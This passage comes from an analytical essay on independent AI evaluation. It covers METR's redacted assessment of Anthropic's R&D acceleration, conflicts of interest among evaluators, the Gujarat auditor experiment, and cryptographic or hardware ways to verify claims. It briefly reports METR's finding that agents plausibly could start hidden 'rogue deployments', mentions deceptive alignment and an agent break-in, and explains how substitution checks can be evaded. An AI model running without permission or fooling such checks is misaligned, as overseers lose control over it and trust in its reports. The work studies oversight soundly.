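METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. In informal Slack polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's most capable internal model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed does not carry over to the whole company.

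The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because METR had access to newer models that Anthropic had not released, and included them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders with access only to the released models could not have made the same estimate.

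METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

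The public sentence was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes the evaluators' view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Only someone who had read both versions of the report could have discovered this.

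### Most of the best evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot repeat METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than it has under the October terms. The evaluators were free to share their highest-level conclusions, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

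Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an explanation of exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. Both reasons may be sincere, but a company protecting only its profits could also have given the second.

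Redaction does more damage when evidence is hard to interpret. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A reader who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether another expert would have reached a different conclusion. METR also saw no sign of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and had little confidence in this finding. Outside experts might have helped METR most on this question, but Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

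As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report but give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second group of experts could read METR's evidence in confidence and say publicly whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's rivals would learn little more, but the public would no longer depend on METR's interpretation alone.

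### What the reader can conclude

A reader who accepts METR's conclusion without seeing its evidence trusts METR to have understood the material and reported it fairly. This is usually better than trusting Anthropic, because METR has less to gain from a particular answer. But the possibility that the evaluator is wrong limits how much a reader can learn from its verdict. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an evaluator would endorse a claim even if it were false, perhaps because the developer misled the evaluator or the evaluator misread the data. An endorsement is then at most 10 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, however strong the hidden evidence is. A reader who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true can raise that to at most about 91%.

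A second evaluator as reliable as the first would raise the ratio to 100 if their mistakes were independent. If half of that 10% comes from the chance that the developer gives both the same incomplete records, the ratio rises only to about 19. A third and fourth evaluator would barely raise it further. Outsiders who want more assurance would do better to pay for evidence that does not come from the developer.

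Readers should also avoid re-estimating the acceleration from the evidence left after the redactions. Anthropic chose what to leave in, so the published evidence may not be a fair sample of the data, and METR based its conclusion on everything it had seen. Readers can still use the published evidence to judge whether METR's methods make sense.

An evaluator's criticism deserves more weight than its praise if the developer would have preferred praise. METR did contradict Anthropic's public account, which suggests that it was not simply protecting the relationship. But the study appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and investors may have welcomed the news that its research had sped up. So although the finding was bad for Anthropic's safety argument, it is hard to say which answer the company would have preferred.

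Some of the study will become easier to check when Anthropic releases the newer models, because outsiders can then test them and see whether the scores fit the trend METR described. Anthropic's later statement to investors that it had met its policy threshold also partly supports METR.

### Lighter redactions

METR had more freedom in an earlier project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which it published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR studied whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could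 not make them very hard to stop.

METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but each decided which of its private information METR could use. Readers can therefore follow more of the argument than in the November study. The subject probably made disclosure easier, since a company can discuss its monitoring without explaining how to build a better model.

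Although the redactions were light, METR did not publish everything of interest. The companies removed some details that supported METR's main claims, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to the conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledged that the need for good working relationships had influenced such choices.

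Each company could also leave the project without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth dropped out after seeing its private results. If METR had been required to name every company that started, readers could have learned something from an exit, as in the earlier calculation about silence, but some companies might have decided not to join. METR considered allowing silent exits a reasonable compromise for a pilot, but did not claim that the pilot provided robust accountability.

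METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in but depended on OpenAI for records of what its agents had done. They published their findings in August. Reuters reported that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

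OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

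If METR and Redwood had stopped after the planned two days, they could have written an honest report based on incomplete evidence, without OpenAI redacting anything. Random checks would not have solved this problem. If a company leaves out the ten worst of 10,000 transcripts, on purpose or by accident, an evaluator could read all the remaining 9,990 without discovering the omission. It would need another record to compare them with, such as a count of how many agents ran or the logs of the company those agents attacked.

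## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its part in the Hugging Face investigation, according to CNBC (2026), but it admitted that worry about deterring other developers had affected how it wrote the report. Even if nobody lies, an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill may keep making close decisions in that company's favour, such as how long to keep searching and how strongly to word a doubt.

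Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe several ties that can cause this. An evaluator may depend on regular contracts from one developer, or its staff may hope for jobs there. Some people with the skills to test AI models used to work for AI companies and may still own shares they cannot yet sell. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

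Developers can also end up with lenient evaluators even if every evaluator is honest and none ever changes its judgement. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and report a serious problem in 60% of their reviews, while the other half are lenient and report one in 20%. A developer rehires any evaluator that found no serious problem, and replaces any other with one picked at random. In the long run, lenient evaluators will do three quarters of the reviews, and the share of reviews that report a serious problem will fall from 40% to 30%.

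In the best-known case, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. But we can't tell from one scandal how often such ties distort audits, or whether an auditor without the consulting fees would have spoken up.

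*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

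Duflo and colleagues' own study is stronger evidence, because they changed how factories got their auditors and measured the effects. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, samples air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the regulator.

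The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams needed a certificate from the regulator, renewed every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and doing one properly at a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the samples.

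The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
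- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated the auditors' readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of factories just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Across all the pollutants, the auditors' reports showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings did.

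Under the new system, that gap shrank by 23 points, to about 5. The audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of factories just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

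Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The size of this effect is uncertain, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power more than 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. More accurate reports seem to have changed factories' behavior only where a bad report had serious consequences.

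Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. The accuracy bonuses probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when they began. The researchers also argued that the changes depend on each other, because an auditor can pocket higher pay if no one checks the work, and checks do little if a reputation for leniency still brings in customers. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive.

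### What carries over to AI

The finding most relevant to AI is that the same auditing firm reported differently when the terms of its work changed. Gujarat had already certified auditors, limited their repeat business and threatened to disqualify them. These measures resemble much of what people now propose for AI evaluators, but they had not been enough to keep the audits honest.

Other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy. An inspector can return to a chimney ten days later with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Most AI risks have no such limit, and two competent teams can get different results from the same model if they use different harnesses. Paying evaluators for accuracy requires knowing the right answer. A funder could partly solve this problem by giving evaluators some models with planted flaws and paying a bonus for each one they find.

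Gujarat also had around 40 interchangeable audit firms. Only a handful of organisations can examine the most capable AI models, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments in fields where getting to know a client takes effort, such as financial auditing.

Auditors in Gujarat made up readings, but nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. The greater worry with AI is that an evaluator will choose an easy question or play down an awkward result. Repeating its tests would not reveal that it had asked the wrong question, so somebody would also have to review its choice of tests.

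### Ties between evaluators and developers in 2026

METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR could probably afford to pay for that use. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and CNBC put the contributions it received in 2024 at $13.6 million. But only the developers can give METR access to their unreleased models, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

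AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, also question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This is a good answer to concerns about money, but it does not address friendships or shared views. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is a better answer to those concerns.

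Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture involves much closer commercial ties. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt Claude, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

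Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year, so it could easily do without Anthropic's fees. The joint business is a more serious conflict of interest, because Accenture has built part of its consulting work around Claude and could lose customers of its own if it wrote a damning report on Claude.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. They wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. A flat fee from the developer would satisfy these conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the joint business group does not appear to satisfy them. Anthropic's criteria, which Clubic's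 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* summarised in October, also exclude evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

OpenAI chose the firm Goodfire to study the inner workings of its models. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Goodfire also has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI, which might make another offer. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

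Most evaluators are much smaller than the developers, which employ thousands of people. CNBC found that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. A small evaluator with one or two large clients depends heavily on keeping them.

Employees who talk to evaluators can also face pressure. OpenAI fired three employees that autumn, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators may learn less from staff, even when the evaluators' contracts allow interviews.

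### Why developers choose their own assessors

Developers choose their evaluators partly because nobody else does. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture itself because the work was urgent and no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. In the long term, it wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources".

Developers also want evaluators who are competent and can keep secrets. Anthropic's criteria include understanding how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Few organisations have this expertise. The fear of leaks is also reasonable, as METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in the first and probed METR's systems in the second, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

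These are good reasons to let a developer reject an unqualified or insecure evaluator, but the developer need not make the final choice. It could strike names from a list, giving its reasons, and an independent body could then choose from the remaining names.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main proposals weakens some ties and leaves others.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
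|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing one developer's fees | Pressure from the contributors as a group |
| Public funding | Dependence on developers' money | Political pressure and budget cuts |
| Assignment by a third party | Developers shopping for a lenient evaluator | A shortage of evaluators to assign |
| Accreditation | Incompetent evaluators | Competition among accredited evaluators to please clients |
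| An auditor of auditors | Biased or careless work that nobody checks | The checker's own need for access and independence |
| Cooling-off periods | Hopes of a job with the developer | A smaller supply of experts |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would select assessors, assign them to developers, and pay them. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million each for the top companies at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between developers.

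Suppose five companies contribute equally to a fund that pays the evaluator. If one threatens to leave over an unwelcome report, the evaluator risks losing a fifth of its budget, which is much less frightening than losing its only client. But if all five dislike strict assessments, they can underfund the evaluator together. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Public funding would too, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly might not welcome strict assessments either. Philanthropy now covers much of the funding shortfall, though Koivula and Tlaie consider it unpredictable and too small.

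Accreditation has the weakest case as a remedy on its own, because Gujarat's auditors were all certified. It becomes more useful if somebody checks the auditors' work and can revoke their certification. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with this power, modelled on the US body that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the accounting reforms of 2002. If such a body repeated one test in five at random, an evaluator that skewed ten results would have an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. After those reforms, public companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

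Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms of engagement stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and that people wait before moving between jobs at developers and auditors. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in how the field develops as well as first-hand knowledge of its problems.

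The field is small, and the people best able to examine a developer may have just left one, so a long waiting period before developers' employees can become evaluators could exclude much of the available talent. It might be better to bar them only from assessing their former employer, and to make them sell their shares in it or step aside. A ban on moving from evaluator to developer deprives the field of less expertise, but it may discourage people from becoming evaluators at all.

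The Gujarat experiment most strongly supports having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, and rechecking a random sample of the evaluator's work. But factories in Gujarat had to submit an audit, and the regulator could close those that refused. If an AI developer is free to turn an evaluator away, the evaluator can lose its access even when its funding is independent.

### What the law and the Accord require

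The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out when a developer that signs it must obtain an independent assessment. The developer appoints the evaluators. It can do without them if its model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The code creates no common fund, so the developer would normally pay. The developer's report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

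The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. NPR quotes their pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which leaves each company to find its own. In October, CNBC reported that nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

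In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using verification organisations. A register helps buyers find auditors, and a framework can set minimum standards for them, but neither by itself determines who hires or pays the auditor.

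In 2025, Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed that the government license private bodies to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

The FRONTIER Act would bring verification organisations into federal law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House in July, with drafting help from Fathom. OpenAI has endorsed the provision on verification, but the bill was still a proposal in October. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that it would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

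The field badly needs to grow, and a market for licensed verifiers could help. But in Gujarat, where certified auditors competed for the business of the factories they audited, the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one. If developers can choose and pay their own verifiers, the licensing body will have to recheck some of the work and withdraw licences from verifiers that keep missing problems.

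## Checking a claim without seeing the secret

An evaluator who works inside a company learns its secrets, and the public then has to trust the evaluator. Cryptographers have developed methods that let anyone check certain claims about a developer's secret without learning it.

### Sealing a document with a hash

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer keep a document secret now and show later that it hasn't changed. The developer runs the document through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. The developer publishes the code now and the document later, and readers hash the document to check whether the codes match.

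This works because nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its code, or to create two documents with the same code. A developer with two such documents could decide later which to reveal. With a 224-bit code, finding a matching pair would take about 5 × 10³³ attempts.

A short or predictable secret needs extra protection. If a developer commits to the sentence "The model failed the test", a reader can hash that sentence and its opposite and see which result matches the published code. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the sentence before hashing it and later reveals both together.

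Anthropic made commitments of this kind on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that software makers had not yet patched over 99% of the flaws the model had found, so describing them would have helped attackers. The team instead published hashes of some of the flaws and of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The hashes covered, among other things, attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. The team promised to publish the document behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever maintained the software.

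If a document matches the hash, that proves Anthropic had the document when it published the hash. But as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, the hash alone proves nothing about what the files contain, and "they could be empty". Even after the document is opened, somebody has to run the exploit or reproduce the fault to prove that the flaw is real.

The commitment also cannot show that a model found the flaw, because an engineer could have found it or given the model a hint. Carlini and colleagues argued that a model cannot have memorised a flaw nobody knew about, which is a good argument against memorisation but not against human help. An outsider with access to the same model could repeat the search on the unpatched program. The team simply gave the model the program's source code, asked it to find a vulnerability and let it work. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under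 $20,000. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

### The envelopes that stay closed

Someone who seals a thousand predictions and opens only the ten that came true can look very well informed. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments a developer made, as well as what was in the ones it opened.

Anthropic (2026) partly solves this problem by keeping a public ledger. On 2 November it listed 7,349 hashes, one for each finding the company had reported or planned to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company never removes a hash and that it marks retracted findings as withdrawn. If the company withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash and a date, but they can still count such cases.

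The number of hashes can differ from the number of separate flaws, because editing a finding creates a new hash and two findings sometimes turn out to be the same bug. Anthropic's total for reported flaws was lower in November than in October because the company had found many duplicates.

The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. A reader who wants to rely on a date needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time by someone outside Anthropic. Anthropic's list of the fields it hashes does not include a random string. The long technical descriptions should make most entries very hard to guess even without one, but adding one would be easy.

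The evidence that the flaws are real comes from people outside Anthropic. Six security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. That rate may not hold for the rest of the nearly 38,000 candidates, because the firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' check. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable but slower measure than the firms' verdicts.

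Commitments could be just as useful for test results. A developer could publish the hash of its list of planned tests before running any of them, then reveal the list with the results. Readers would then know that the developer had not changed the list to suit the results, even if the tests had to stay secret until then. Organisers of public challenges can commit to their answers in a similar way.

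### Proving a score without showing the model

Using a commitment means eventually revealing the secret, and a developer will not want to reveal its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about the weights without revealing them.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test scores. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, translates the model's calculations into a long list of equations, and runs the test. For each answer, it produces a proof that the weights with this hash, applied to this question, give this answer. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. If the developer also wants to hide the individual answers, it can add a proof that covers the marking and reveal only the total.

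Roughly speaking, the method turns the equations into polynomials that are identical only if the calculation is correct, so the person checking can compare them at one random point instead of going through every equation. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. South and colleagues' largest language model needed about 9.4 million equations, which implies a degree in the tens of millions. Such systems typically choose the point from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, so the chance that an incorrect calculation passes is below one in 10⁶⁰, as long as the underlying cryptography is sound.

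The drawback is the work needed to produce the proof. That language model had only 250,000 parameters (individual weights), yet proving a single output token took 46 minutes. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. The prover also needed a 219-gigabyte key file. Proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would have taken about a month on one such machine, though several machines could share the work.

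*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training. In its protocol, ZkAudit, the developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question about either, such as whether the data contain a copyrighted work, and receive an answer with a proof. The paper demonstrated this on models that recommend products or classify images. The protocol reveals the model's architecture, and it cannot detect tampering that occurred before the developer committed to the data. Training is also much harder to prove than a single answer, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because it takes far more computation and often involves randomness.

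Proofs of single runs have improved greatly. *NanoZK* (2026) and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) report proof times for versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a time for zkLLM, a 2024 system designed for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving training, covers models of up to 13 billion parameters.

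| Source | Parameters | Proving time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes | One output token |
| *NanoZK* | 124 million | About 14 minutes (projected) | All 12 layers, one after another |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 124 million | 1.7 minutes | A 16-token input |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | One run, using zkLLM |
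| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes | The operations its proof covers, for 512 tokens |

The researchers used different machines and proved different amounts of work, so the table shows only a broad trend. If test proofs ran at the speed shown in the last row, proving 1,000 answers of 512 tokens each would take about 36 hours. A developer could manage that for a model of this size.

Proving takes much longer for long tasks. One step of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, took 56–64% of *zkLLMPoT*'s proving time in models with one to two billion parameters. The work in this step grows with the square of the number of tokens. If the step took about the same share in the 13-billion-parameter model, it alone would take about nine days for an agent's record of 51,200 tokens, 100 times as long.

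The time required also depends on whether one proof can cover many tokens. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that, if every token needed its own proof, zkLLM would take about 23 days to prepare commitments and 18 days to produce proofs for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described such proofs as "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. Proofs are therefore probably practical for short tests of small models, but not yet for long tests of the most capable ones.

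Checking only part of a model's calculation saves work. In the faster protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI*, the developer commits to a record of the model's internal activity and then opens only the values along a path through the network. Making the commitment took about 6 milliseconds and checking the path about 12. However, the developer has to reveal the weights on that path, and the rest of the calculation goes unchecked.

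### A sealed chip

Secure hardware offers another way to combine a secret model with a secret test. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run AI tests in one:

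1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement, called a hardware attestation, that identifies the software and the key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and the enclave adds it to a public log.
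5. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash does not match the one in the log.

This set-up hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. ARC Prize could use it to turn its semi-private games into a fully held-out test.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU and 110 times slower, mostly because it could not use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with secure GPUs to reduce the extra cost to about five times.

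Measurements by Cai, Shi and colleagues in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) suggest the slowdown could be much smaller. They ran another 8-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia H100 GPU with the GPU's security features on and off. With them on, the model produced 15% fewer tokens per second when it handled one request at a time, but only 3% fewer when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service works. However, Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that this kind of protection did not yet work across several GPUs, and the largest models need many.

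Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to test a compressed copy of the model. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU. Their protocol can prove that a compressed copy came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. If the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous skill, a weaker copy could fail the test even though the original has the skill.

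Users of secure hardware have to trust its manufacturer, because anyone who obtained the signing key could forge a statement. Researchers have also repeatedly found weaknesses in the hardware. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing, while others interfere with the memory or the enclave as it runs. Manufacturers can fix many of these weaknesses and stop accepting signatures from vulnerable versions, but this does not help with a test somebody already rigged. The danger is greater if the developer owns the machines, because it can work on them for months without anyone watching.

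Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers makes results harder to forge but leaks more likely. Suppose each of three designs has a 5% chance of a serious weakness, independently of the others. If readers accept a result only when all three chips agree, an attacker can forge it only if all three designs are weak, which has a chance of about 1 in 8,000. But one weak design is enough to leak the weights or the questions, and the chance that at least one design is weak is about 14%. A developer that cares more about protecting its weights than about convincing doubters will prefer one design.

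### Is it the model that customers get?

Even a perfect proof about one model does not apply to another that the company sells under the same name. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model, or a quantised version, which stores the weights less precisely. It may also do this innocently, for instance to keep up with demand.

Cai and colleagues examined whether customers could detect substitution through an ordinary interface. They found that the simplest tests fail easily:

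- **Asking the model.** Models gave at most their family name and developer, and an instruction to say "LLaMA" often fooled this test.
- **Recognising its style.** Earlier research had told different companies' models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to compare original models with quantised versions, it was right about half the time, no better than a coin toss.
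- **Comparing many answers statistically.** When a provider substituted a quantised model for 20% of requests, a standard test detected it hardly more often than it raised false alarms.
- **Repeating a benchmark.** One version of Llama scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and 77.8% when quantised. A provider can also recognise well-known questions and send only those to the genuine model.

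Log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, worked best. They can reveal even a quantised version of the model. But ordinary changes in software and hardware also cause small differences, and the tester needs a copy of the genuine weights for comparison. Of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four, including Anthropic, did not supply log probabilities.

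A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), needs only the text of the answers. It looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any randomness setting. The researchers tested it on 26 honest services, each running one of two open models, and on several substitutes. It wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested.

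At those rates, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 10. If 5% of providers cheat, an alarm raises the chance that a particular provider is cheating from 5% to about 34%. That is a good reason to investigate, but not to accuse the provider publicly.

These tests suit open models better than closed ones such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because outsiders have no genuine copy of a closed model. An evaluator with access before release could save a large sample of answers and later compare them with the public product's answers. The comparison could still raise false alarms if the developer had added classifiers or changed the model's instructions in the meantime.

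A better check is possible if the developer cooperates. It could publish a hash of the tested weights in the system card, and customers could then challenge it to prove that a particular answer came from those weights. South and colleagues suggest answering the customer immediately and producing the proof later, so that the proof does not slow down the service. If the developer substituted another model for 10% of requests and customers challenged 30 answers at random, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of those answers came from the substitute. The developer must not know in advance which answers customers will challenge, and it must be able to reproduce the calculation closely despite any randomness in how the model chooses its words.

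A matching hash covers only the weights. For a claim about safeguards, the developer would also have to hash the classifiers and the instructions, and publish a new hash whenever it changed them.

### Selection and weak tests

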